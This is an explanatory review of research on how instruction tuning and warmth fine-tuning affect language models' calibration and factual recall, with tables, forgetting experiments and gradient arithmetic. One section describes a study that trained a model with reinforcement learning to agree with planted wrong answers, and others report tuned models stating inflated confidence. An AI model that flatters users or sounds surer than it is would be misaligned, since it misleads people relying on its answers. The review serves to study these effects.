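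The tuned Gemma models have close to the worst ECE they could get. A model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, which would be 0.60 for Gemma 3 12B on MMLU-Pro. Its actual ECE was 0.53.

Hu and colleagues call the loss of calibration an apparently inherent side effect of current instruction tuning. However, Llama's ECE after tuning was less than half that of any other model in the table, so the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on how a company tunes its models. Hu and colleagues also partly reversed the loss by merging each tuned model with its base model.

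### How much the chat template adds

These comparisons don't separate the effect of the tuned weights from that of the chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two on MMLU, and the table shows the ECE of each version.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
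| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Tuning and the template both made these models more accurate but less well calibrated. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1, and the template added another 1.1 points to accuracy and 2.7 to ECE.

The source of the loss differed between model families, which the averages don't show. Tuning accounted for nearly all of the loss in Gemma and Qwen. In the two Llama models, where the loss was small, the template accounted for about half of it.

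### Why the two studies' figures differ

After tuning, Gemma 3 27B has an ECE of 0.48 in the first table and 0.25 in the second. Most of that gap comes from the benchmarks, since the tuned model got 52% of the questions wrong on MMLU-Pro (first table) and 26% wrong on MMLU (second table). A model that is nearly certain of almost every answer has an ECE close to its error rate, as this one does on both tests, so the same overconfidence produces about twice the ECE on the harder test.

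Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, had a similar ECE on both tests (0.19 and 0.17), although its accuracy was 38% on one and 69% on the other. Its confidence must therefore have been much lower on the harder questions, averaging no more than about 57%, though that is still too high.

Another possible cause of the gap between these two tables is which answers the researchers scored. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but their results fit scoring only the chosen answer. The tuned Gemma 3 4B got 58% of questions right. If it had been 100% sure every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.21 across all four options, or 0.42 for the chosen answers alone. They report 0.416, which is close to the second figure. The difference in which options were scored therefore probably explains little of the gap, though it matters in their other experiments.

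The prompts differed too. Hu and colleagues put five worked examples before each MMLU-Pro question, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed only the question and its options. Hu and colleagues don't say whether they used the chat template, but judging by the second table, the template would change Gemma's ECE by only a few points.

### Confident errors in open-ended answers

Multiple-choice tests are very different from conversation. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions without answer options, many about obscure people and things. It measured confidence by the length-adjusted probability of each answer.

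Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all five pairs of base and tuned models, for example from 0.02 to 0.26 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.04 to 0.40 in Qwen3 8B. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points, which can explain less than half of the increase in ECE in each pair. The rest must come from higher confidence. Each base model gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while each tuned model gave 560 to 2,061.

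Asking the same question several times did little to expose these errors. In base models, disagreement between repeated answers separated right from wrong fairly well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In tuned models, the score fell to 0.51. For about two-thirds of their confident errors, the tuned models gave the same wrong name again when the researchers sampled more answers.

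Huang and colleagues also removed the chat template. The table counts the wrong answers with at least 95% confidence.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The paper's own counts don't support its conclusion that the weights account for most of the overconfidence. The chat template added about half of the extra confident errors in Mistral, two-thirds in Qwen and 85% in Llama. The weights still matter, since even without the template the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. The exact multiples are unreliable because the paper gives two different counts of confident errors for Qwen3 8B with its template, 924 in this comparison and 1,768 in the main one.

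The template may matter more here than on MMLU because of how chat models phrase their answers. Suppose a model is only 50% sure of a name. If the answer is just the name, and the name is a single token, the length-adjusted confidence is 50%. If the same name appears in a 20-token sentence whose other tokens are almost certain, it is $0.5^{1/20}$, or about 97%. A chattier answer can therefore look more confident on this measure even when the model is no surer of the fact. This would be a problem for any study that used the measure to compare warm and plain replies.

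### Higher confidence in the assistant's own answers

The template also assigns roles, which affect confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an MMLU question with a proposed answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models reported higher confidence when the answer appeared as their own, which the researchers call "ownership bias".

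The table shows how many percentage points higher each figure was when the answer came from the assistant. The first two columns of figures are averages over the six open models.

| How confidence was collected | Confidence | ECE | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True): probability of the token "true" | 15.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Choice of seven phrases | 26.8 | 26.1 | 22.2 |

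The bias was largest for confidence expressed in words, the kind that users of a chat assistant see. It also appeared on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options. On these tests, confidence rose by about 8 to 20 points on average, depending on the test and method.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted each of the four options in turn as either the assistant's answer or the user's, so most of the answers were wrong and many were ones the model would never have picked. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but it added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers came from the assistant, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give.

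The wording of the prompts may explain part of the effect. For confidence stated as percentages or phrases, one version of the prompt used "your answer" and the other used "the answer". Even so, the result is the opposite of what we would expect from sycophancy, which should make a model more confident in the user's answer. The result also suggests a simple way to reduce overconfidence by presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence.

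Ownership bias comes from the layout of a conversation. The experiment did not make the assistant sound warmer, so a blunt assistant may well have the same bias.

### Stated confidence can improve for the wrong reason

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models with their tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose after tuning in all nine cases when they took confidence from answer probabilities, but fell in six of the nine when they asked the models for a percentage.

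Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated percentages became less well calibrated after tuning, with average ECE rising from 0.39 to 0.55 without the template and 0.61 with it. Their results probably disagree with those of Proskurina and colleagues because they asked about all four options, while Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the one the model picked. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that states 90% confidence in every option scores much worse when asked about all of them.

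Even the improvement that Proskurina and colleagues found may not mean much. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Base: accuracy | Base: stated confidence | Base: ECE | Tuned: accuracy | Tuned: stated confidence | Tuned: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2% | 49.2% | 0.33 | 82.2% | 90.4% | 0.09 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% | 46.8% | 0.24 | 75.9% | 91.1% | 0.16 |
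| MMLU | 64.1% | 48.2% | 0.17 | 68.4% | 91.8% | 0.24 |

The base model's average stated confidence was just under 50% on every test, and the tuned model's was about 91%, regardless of the test's difficulty. Tuning improved ECE on the two easier tests, where accuracy was closer to 91% than to 50%, and worsened it on MMLU, where accuracy was closer to 50%. So Llama was better calibrated on the easier tests mainly because tuning had made it more confident on every test.

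### Not all fine-tuning has this effect

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why base models are well calibrated in the first place. In pretraining, the penalty for each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a model gives its answers 70% probability but is right only 60% of the time. Treating everything else as a single alternative, its average penalty is

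$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the penalty would fall to about 0.673. Pretraining should produce such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict what kind of answer it will give before it starts writing.

SFT uses the same penalty, so it should also reward calibration, at least on questions like those in the training data. RLHF and DPO optimise for something else, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration from them. Separately, reward models may give higher scores to confident wording.

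To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated whether they answered in a word or in a full sentence. This is some evidence that wordier phrasing doesn't harm calibration by itself, although answering in full sentences is different from answering warmly. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and the one trained only with SFT were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO.

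*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports a similar result from training Qwen3 4B in three ways on the same data. SFT cut average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, made confidence less reliable. But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included practice at judging whether answers were correct, which SFT on friendly conversations would not provide.

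Ordinary SFT is less predictable. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, with models fine-tuned on translation, question answering and mathematics. After fine-tuning, confidence was worse at ranking good answers above bad ones in 112 cases and better in 104. Ranking is a different property from ECE, but the results show that SFT can either improve or worsen a model's confidence scores. Huang and colleagues report that SFT had already made a Llama model's probabilities more concentrated before preference training concentrated them further.

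This matters for style because developers can train the same tone in different ways. Ibrahim and colleagues made their models warm with SFT, while Maiya and colleagues started their character training with DPO. If the theory is right, there is more reason to worry about overconfidence in the models trained with DPO.

### No direct test of tone

The calibration lost in instruction tuning is weak evidence about the effect of tone, because besides teaching a model to sound like an assistant, instruction tuning teaches it to answer questions, follow a format and refuse some requests. Companies' released models have usually gone through several kinds of training. Much of the overconfidence also shows up in the probability a model assigns to a single answer letter, which has no tone. Learning to sound friendly could still have contributed, but these comparisons can't isolate its effect.

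The closest study to a direct test is about sycophancy. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B to agree with planted wrong answers. The reward was 1 for agreeing, 0.2 for hedging and -1 for contradicting, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. For a neutral control, the study used SFT on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

Calibration did not collapse in this study, despite its title. On 1,000 MMLU questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the neutral control and 0.103 for the sycophantic model. The sycophantic model's differences from the other two could easily be chance (p = 0.38 against the original and 0.41 against the control). But the study can't rule out an effect of a few percentage points, because the 95% interval for the sycophantic model's ECE runs from 0.082 to 0.135.

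The training may have been too weak. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts, and Sahoo thinks this resistance limited the effect. Sahoo calls the original model a base model but says instruction tuning made it resistant. If it was the instruction-tuned release, it may have lost much of its calibration before the experiment started.

The test was also very unlike conversation. Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities of the letters A to D, so a model that had learned to write "I'm absolutely certain" in its replies could have scored the same as before. Because the reward favored both agreement and confident wording, a clear rise in ECE would not have shown which one caused it.

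There is even less evidence on the newest models. GPT-5.2 showed ownership bias, and the 15 frontier models in *ConfidenceBench* often stated confidence that didn't match their accuracy, but neither result compares a model before and after tuning. Outside researchers can't make that comparison unless a developer releases the base version, so nearly all the figures here come from open models with 70 billion weights or fewer.

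## Can learning a tone overwrite stored facts?

The same weights hold a model's facts and produce its tone, so training that changes the tone could also damage the facts. This may be one reason models trained to sound warm make more errors. Fine-tuning can make a model fail on questions it used to get right, mainly when the training data contains facts that are new to it. But the evidence so far suggests that damage to stored facts explains only a small part of the errors in warm models.

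### Catastrophic forgetting

McCloskey and Cohen drew attention to catastrophic forgetting in 1989 with a small network that learned to add. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they trained the network on 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 5 + 1, until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums that involve adding two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15.

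People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but usually gradually. The network forgot so abruptly because it stored everything in one set of shared weights. Sharing weights lets a network apply what it learned from one example to another, but it also means that learning a new item can disturb old ones. The more easily the weights change, the faster the network learns new material and forgets old material, which researchers call the stability–plasticity trade-off.

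French argued that forgetting comes mostly from overlap between a network's internal representations of old and new items. He also describes how McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic forgetting disappeared when they first trained a network on a broad sample of a very regular subject. New examples then resembled the old ones and disrupted little of what the network had learned. Language models are pretrained on extremely broad text, which may help protect their grammar in the same way. It should protect isolated facts less, because knowing the capital of France doesn't help predict the capital of Peru.

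### Learning new facts can damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S language model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first sorted thousands of factual questions by how well the base model already knew the answers. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as "highly known" if the top answer was always right, and as "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer, even in the samples. The cases in between were "maybe known" or "weakly known".

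They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When its accuracy on test questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. By 50 epochs the model had learned everything in the training data, and the unknown facts were lowering its test accuracy. In the worst case, where all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

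Training on unknown answers to questions like "Where is this place located?" also made the model worse at unrelated questions like "Who founded this company?" Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to give answers that its stored facts didn't support. When they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", longer training stopped lowering accuracy on the questions the model answered. This result fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that storing new facts caused the damage, because the replacement left no new facts to store.

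The paper's regression gives some reason to doubt that a general habit explains all of the harm. Learning unknown facts did almost three times as much harm on question types that appeared in training as on other types (coefficients of −8.3 and −3.0). But the benefit of learning known facts shrank by a similar proportion on the other types, so those types may just respond less to training of any kind.

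### Training only on known facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and tried to find the cause. They trained their main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. To measure whether it kept what it knew, they tested its accuracy on other highly known facts that they had left out of training.

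In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model began to learn the unknown facts. It did not fall when Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts alone. The pattern was the same in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where training with unknown facts left accuracy 11 to 12 points lower than training without them.

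Facts that the model knew less well behaved differently. The table gives approximate accuracy on held-out facts in the 1.5B model. (For highly known facts, it shows a fall of 13 points from the untuned model.)

| Held-out facts | Before tuning | Tuned on known and unknown facts | Tuned on known facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 93% | 80% | 95% |
| Maybe known | 64% | 43% | 60% |
| Weakly known | 15–17% | 14% | 4–5% |

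Unknown facts did the most damage to the "maybe known" group. In the last row, the model lost about two-thirds of its already low accuracy on weakly known facts, so training on known facts can also do harm. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts reinforces a way of retrieving answers that doesn't work for obscure facts.

### Similar names cause more forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model might learn a habit of giving baseless answers, it might run out of capacity to store facts, or new facts might interfere with old facts about similar things. To tell these apart, they invented places and trained the model to say which country each was in. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

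Learning a million invented place names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning random identifiers lowered it by only 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. If habit or lack of room were the cause, both kinds of name should have done similar damage, since the model learned all of the invented facts in both cases. The drop was 38 to 41 points for place names and about 4 for identifiers, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random codes.

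Kaplan and colleagues also created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. They used cosine similarity to compare the untuned model's internal representations of each kind of name with its representations of real cities. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

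| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Place names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting rose steadily with a similarity that existed before training. This is strong evidence against the model having run out of capacity. It is weaker evidence against the model having learned a habit of giving baseless answers, because a habit can also depend on similarity. A model that learns to give baseless answers about Bergadena might also give them about Milan, while one that learns to do so about things that look like "Loc_fcfb46ee" may not.

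The best evidence for interference is that the model's internal representations of held-out places drifted by about 5% when it learned identifiers and 11% when it learned place names. Kaplan and colleagues kept the drift near 5% and prevented most of the forgetting with self-distillation, which penalises a model for departing from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself.

### How one fact can push out another

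To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's knowledge as an associative memory, a store that links each subject to an answer. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a vector $k_x$, called its key. Each answer $y$, such as Italy, has a vector $u_y$. The memory is a matrix that adds up one product for every stored fact, where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top$$

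For a question about $x$, every possible answer gets a score, and the highest score wins:

$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

Keys of similar subjects overlap, so a question about Milan also picks up some of what the memory holds about other cities.

Now suppose that the model trains on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$. One training step changes the memory by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\, k_j^\top$$

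Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for those answers. If the model already gives $a$ a probability of nearly 100%, then $\bar{u}$ is almost equal to $u_a$ and the step changes almost nothing, so known facts are mostly safe to train on.

The step also changes the scores for an old subject $h$ that was not in the training data:

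$$u_y^\top \Delta W k_h = \eta\; u_y^\top(u_a - \bar{u}) \times k_j^\top k_h$$

The last factor, $k_j^\top k_h$, is the overlap between the two keys. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once "Greece" scores higher than "Italy" for Milan.

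For example, suppose that Italy's score leads Greece's by 0.3, and that each update adds 0.1 times the overlap to Greece's score. At an overlap of 0.7, each update adds 0.07, so Greece takes the lead on the fifth update. At an overlap of 0.1, each update adds 0.01, so the answer doesn't change until the 31st.

The same example suggests how forgetting could affect calibration. After four updates the answer is still right, but the model is almost as confident in Greece as in Italy. An accuracy test would not detect this change. After ten updates, Greece leads by 0.4, more than Italy's original lead, and the model is confidently wrong. The effect on calibration is an inference from the formula, because Kaplan and colleagues measured only accuracy.

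In a real training set, new facts have many different answers, so their effects partly cancel out. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting $h$ as

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

where $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer, $d$ is the length of the vectors, and $S_h$ is the sum of the squared overlaps between $h$ and every new subject. The function $g$ decreases, so forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, more overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely when the right answer has a big lead. This fits the larger losses on "maybe known" facts, whose leads are presumably small.

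The formula ranks conditions correctly within each experiment, but not across experiments if the measured similarities are used as overlaps. A million identifiers at a similarity of 0.45 give an $S_h$ of about 200,000, while 10,000 place names at 0.71 give about 5,000. The identifiers should have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the place names. One likely reason is that the vectors for all names share a large component, which inflates the similarities, so the true overlap between an identifier and a city may be close to zero. The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, but the drift measurements show that they move. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions will cause more forgetting, not how much.

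### Lost facts and failed recall

A model that gives a wrong answer may still hold the fact but fail to retrieve it, like a person who can't think of a name until someone says the first letter. French describes an early test by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who measured how long a network took to relearn what it seemed to have forgotten. It often relearned the material very quickly, which suggests that much of it had survived, though later work found that this wasn't always so.

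Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that drops in performance after new training often come from a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a task, rather than a loss of the knowledge itself. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that frontier models encode nearly all the facts in the study's benchmark but often fail to recall them. Letting the models reason before answering corrected a substantial fraction of these failures.

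*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that fine-tuning can hide facts without erasing them. The researchers trained a small model on invented biographies and split the possible answers, such as cities and employers, into two halves. One group of people had answers from the first half, and another had answers from the second. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second half.

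Recall of the first group collapsed almost at once, partly recovered, and then declined slowly. The recovery happened even though the model never saw those people again. Palit and colleagues attribute this pattern to two processes. Early in training, the quickest way to reduce errors is to push every internal state towards the half with the new answers, which hides the old facts but keeps them distinct. Once the model has learned the new people individually, this shared push interferes, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss. When they subtracted the shared push, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

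Palit and colleagues found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, using real facts that the model already knew. Recall of those facts dropped during training on new facts. It later recovered if the new facts paired invented people with random answers, but not if they paired real products with their manufacturers. They think this is because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of company, so the shared change to the weights stayed useful and training never reversed it. But removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction did nothing. Much of what looked like steady erasure was therefore a failure of recall, at least in this one small model.

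Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the forgetting they found may also be failed recall. However, the real and invented places in their main experiment had the same countries as answers, and Palit and colleagues found that when old and new facts share answers, the old facts mostly suffer the slow, lasting kind of loss. Kaplan and colleagues also found that held-out places moved relative to one another, not just in a common direction, which fits lasting damage better than a shared push.

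### Does this happen when a model learns a tone?

There seems to be no published test of whether warmth fine-tuning overwrites facts, so applying these results to tone is only a proposal. Suppose a smaller model is trained on warm replies that ChatGPT wrote and GPT-4o then rewrote. Those replies will probably contain names, dates and claims that the smaller model hasn't learned, including any mistakes by ChatGPT or GPT-4o. Learning them could damage nearby facts, even though the training was meant only to change the tone. Ordinary chat data can also reduce factual accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues found a smaller loss after training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses.

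New facts in the training data could help explain why the neutral models of Shi and colleagues lost about as much accuracy as the warm ones, since both learned from the same conversations. New facts poorly explain the extra errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found in warm models. The cold replies should have contained much the same facts as the warm ones, yet training on them did little or no harm.

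The amount of training also counts against the proposal. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, accuracy on held-out facts was still at or near its peak after one or two epochs of about 1,000 weight updates each. In both forgetting studies, most of the damage came after the model had started to learn the unknown facts. The two warmth studies used only about 200 and 500 updates, at lower learning rates, so neither was likely to teach a model many new facts. This comparison is rough because the training data and methods were different.

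The differences between the Oxford models don't fit well either. Llama 8B, the smallest, probably had the most to learn from ChatGPT's answers, and GPT-4o the least. Yet GPT-4o's error rate on plain questions rose more than Llama 8B's.

Based on the known-facts experiment, the model should forget little if the warm replies contain no unknown facts, except perhaps facts it could already barely recall. This prediction is uncertain because Kaplan and colleagues trained their model on short factual answers in the same format as the test and did not change its tone.

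The warm models' MMLU scores are further evidence against erasure. If training had wiped out much of a model's knowledge, the model should also do worse on multiple-choice questions, but only one of the five Oxford models, Llama 8B, clearly did.

MMLU can't rule out more limited forgetting. It covers academic subjects, where the right answer may often have a large lead over the alternatives, and a model could lose obscure facts with smaller leads without much change in its score. MMLU is even worse at detecting failed recall, because the right answer is already on the page and has to beat only three others, while in free text it has to beat everything else the model could write. In a simplified version of their model, Palit and colleagues found that most of the hidden facts still ranked first among answers from their own half, even when the collapse was at its worst. A model in that state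 could do well on a multiple-choice test but badly in conversation.

Failed recall is therefore a more plausible explanation than erasure for the errors of warm models. It also fits the finding that a warm system prompt can lower accuracy, since a prompt doesn't change the stored facts. The results of Palit and colleagues suggest one way that training could cause failed recall. Every warm reply in the training data favors the same kind of change, which could shift the model's internal states in a common direction and keep it from recalling some facts. Because a friendly tone keeps reducing the training error on every example, training might never reverse the shift, as with the real products in OLMo 2. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by removing the main direction of the weight updates from a warm model and checking whether the right answers return.

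## How can a training step that improves tone worsen truthfulness?

Training on warm replies adjusts a model's weights to make those replies more likely, and the same adjustments can make true answers less likely. Whether one step does this depends mostly on the dot product of two gradients, one for tone and one for truthfulness. Anyone with access to the weights could calculate it, but no one seems to have published a measurement of it during fine-tuning. The nearest evidence comes from other pairs of goals, such as safety and usefulness.

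### The arithmetic of one step

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a set of examples. Its gradient is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights a short way in the opposite direction. If $\theta$ is the weights, $\eta$ the learning rate and $g_{\text{tone}}$ the gradient of the loss on warm replies, one step is

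$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{tone}}$$

Now take a second loss, $L_{\text{truth}}$, which is low when the model gives correct answers a high probability, and call its gradient $g_{\text{truth}}$. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes this loss by about $g_{\text{truth}} \cdot \Delta\theta$, which is each weight's change times its slope, added up over all the weights. Here $\Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_{\text{tone}}$, so

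$$\Delta L_{\text{truth}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{tone}} \cdot g_{\text{truth}}$$

A step that improves tone also improves truthfulness if the dot product is positive, and worsens it if the dot product is negative. This is only a first-order approximation, because it treats the loss as changing linearly over the step.

For example, suppose a model has just two weights, with a tone gradient of (3, 1), a truth gradient of (−1, 2) and a learning rate of 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. The tone loss falls by 0.1 × (3² + 1²) = 1.0, and the truth loss rises by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The truth loss rises because lowering the first weight worsens truthfulness while improving tone, and the step moves that weight three times as far as the second, which reduces both losses when lowered.

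### Removing the conflict

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when their dot product is negative. Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), removes the part of one gradient that points against the other:

$$g'_{\text{tone}} = g_{\text{tone}} - \frac{g_{\text{tone}} \cdot g_{\text{truth}}}{\lVert g_{\text{truth}} \rVert^2}\; g_{\text{truth}}$$

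In the example, this gives (3, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4). Its dot product with the truth gradient is now zero, so the truth loss stays the same to first order, while the tone loss still falls by 0.98.

The projection gives up little of the tone improvement because the two gradients conflict only mildly. The share lost is the square of the cosine between them (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths). Here the cosine is −0.14, so the share is about 2%.

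PCGrad was designed for models that learn several tasks at once, so the full method adjusts both gradients and then adds them. The table compares the full method with simpler steps from the same starting point.

| Step | Direction | Change in tone loss | Change in truth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone only | (3, 1) | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Tone only, conflict removed | (2.8, 1.4) | −0.98 | 0 |
| Both gradients added | (2, 3) | −0.9 | −0.4 |
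| Full PCGrad | (2.1, 3.5) | −0.98 | −0.49 |

Adding the two gradients lowers both losses even though the gradients conflict. Yu and colleagues likewise argue that conflict does little harm by itself but becomes a serious problem when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. Warmth fine-tuning is at greater risk because it usually includes no loss term for truthfulness, so nothing in the update offsets the damage.

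Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on image recognition and simulated robots, but not on language models. In one benchmark, a robot arm learned all ten tasks with PCGrad but only half of them with ordinary joint training. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad works well only if it projects the gradients in a random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part isn't always right.

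### From one step to a finished model

Gradient interference is a property of a single step. Forgetting is what remains after many steps, and to first order it is the sum of their effects:

$$L_{\text{truth}}(\theta_T) - L_{\text{truth}}(\theta_0) \approx -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_{\text{tone}}(\theta_t) \cdot g_{\text{truth}}(\theta_t)$$

Some steps raise the truth loss and others lower it, so even frequent interference can leave little forgetting overall. Many steps that each have almost no effect can also add up to a lot of forgetting. Ibrahim and colleagues found a 7.43-point rise in errors after about 200 updates, an average of roughly 0.04 points per update.

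Negative transfer is a comparison between two finished models. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define it by the condition

$$R(A(S, T)) > R(A(\varnothing, T))$$

Here $A$ is a training method, $T$ is data from the task of interest, $S$ is data from some other task, and $R$ is the expected error on the task of interest. Negative transfer occurs when adding $S$ increases that error, and the difference between the two sides is the size of the increase. Both sides use the same method because otherwise a change of method could cause the difference.

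For a chatbot, $T$ would be the factual training it already has and $S$ the friendly conversations. Whether the transfer is negative then depends on which model is used for comparison. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy on TriviaQA after warm tuning, but lost more after neutral tuning. Training on the warm conversations caused negative transfer compared with no fine-tuning, but the warm wording helped compared with the original wording.

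Wang and colleagues trace negative transfer to differences between the two datasets in the questions, the answers paired with them, or both. This weakens the contrast that Shi and colleagues draw between warmth and distribution shift, because rewriting replies to sound warm changes the answers paired with each question and is therefore itself a distribution shift. The important question is which part of the shift causes the harm.

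Gradients allow the same split. If $g_{\text{neutral}}$ is the gradient on the original replies and $g_{\text{warm}}$ the gradient on the warm rewrites, both taken at the same weights, then

$$g_{\text{warm}} \cdot g_{\text{truth}} = g_{\text{neutral}} \cdot g_{\text{truth}} + (g_{\text{warm}} - g_{\text{neutral}}) \cdot g_{\text{truth}}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the conversations, and the second is the effect of the warm wording. The losses in Shi and colleagues' neutral models suggest that the first term was negative on average. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold training suggests that the warm wording was harmful. Neither team measured gradients, so both readings are inferences from test scores.

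### Higher confidence in the same answer

A step can also change a model's confidence while its answer stays the same. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out how training on one prompt $x_u$ with reply $y_u$ changes the model's log-probabilities for another prompt $x_o$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

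This works much like the associative-memory model of Kaplan and colleagues. The term $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's current prediction and the training reply. $\mathcal{K}$ contains dot products between the gradients for the two prompts and plays the same role as the overlap between keys in that model. $\mathcal{A}$ keeps the probabilities adding up to 100%.

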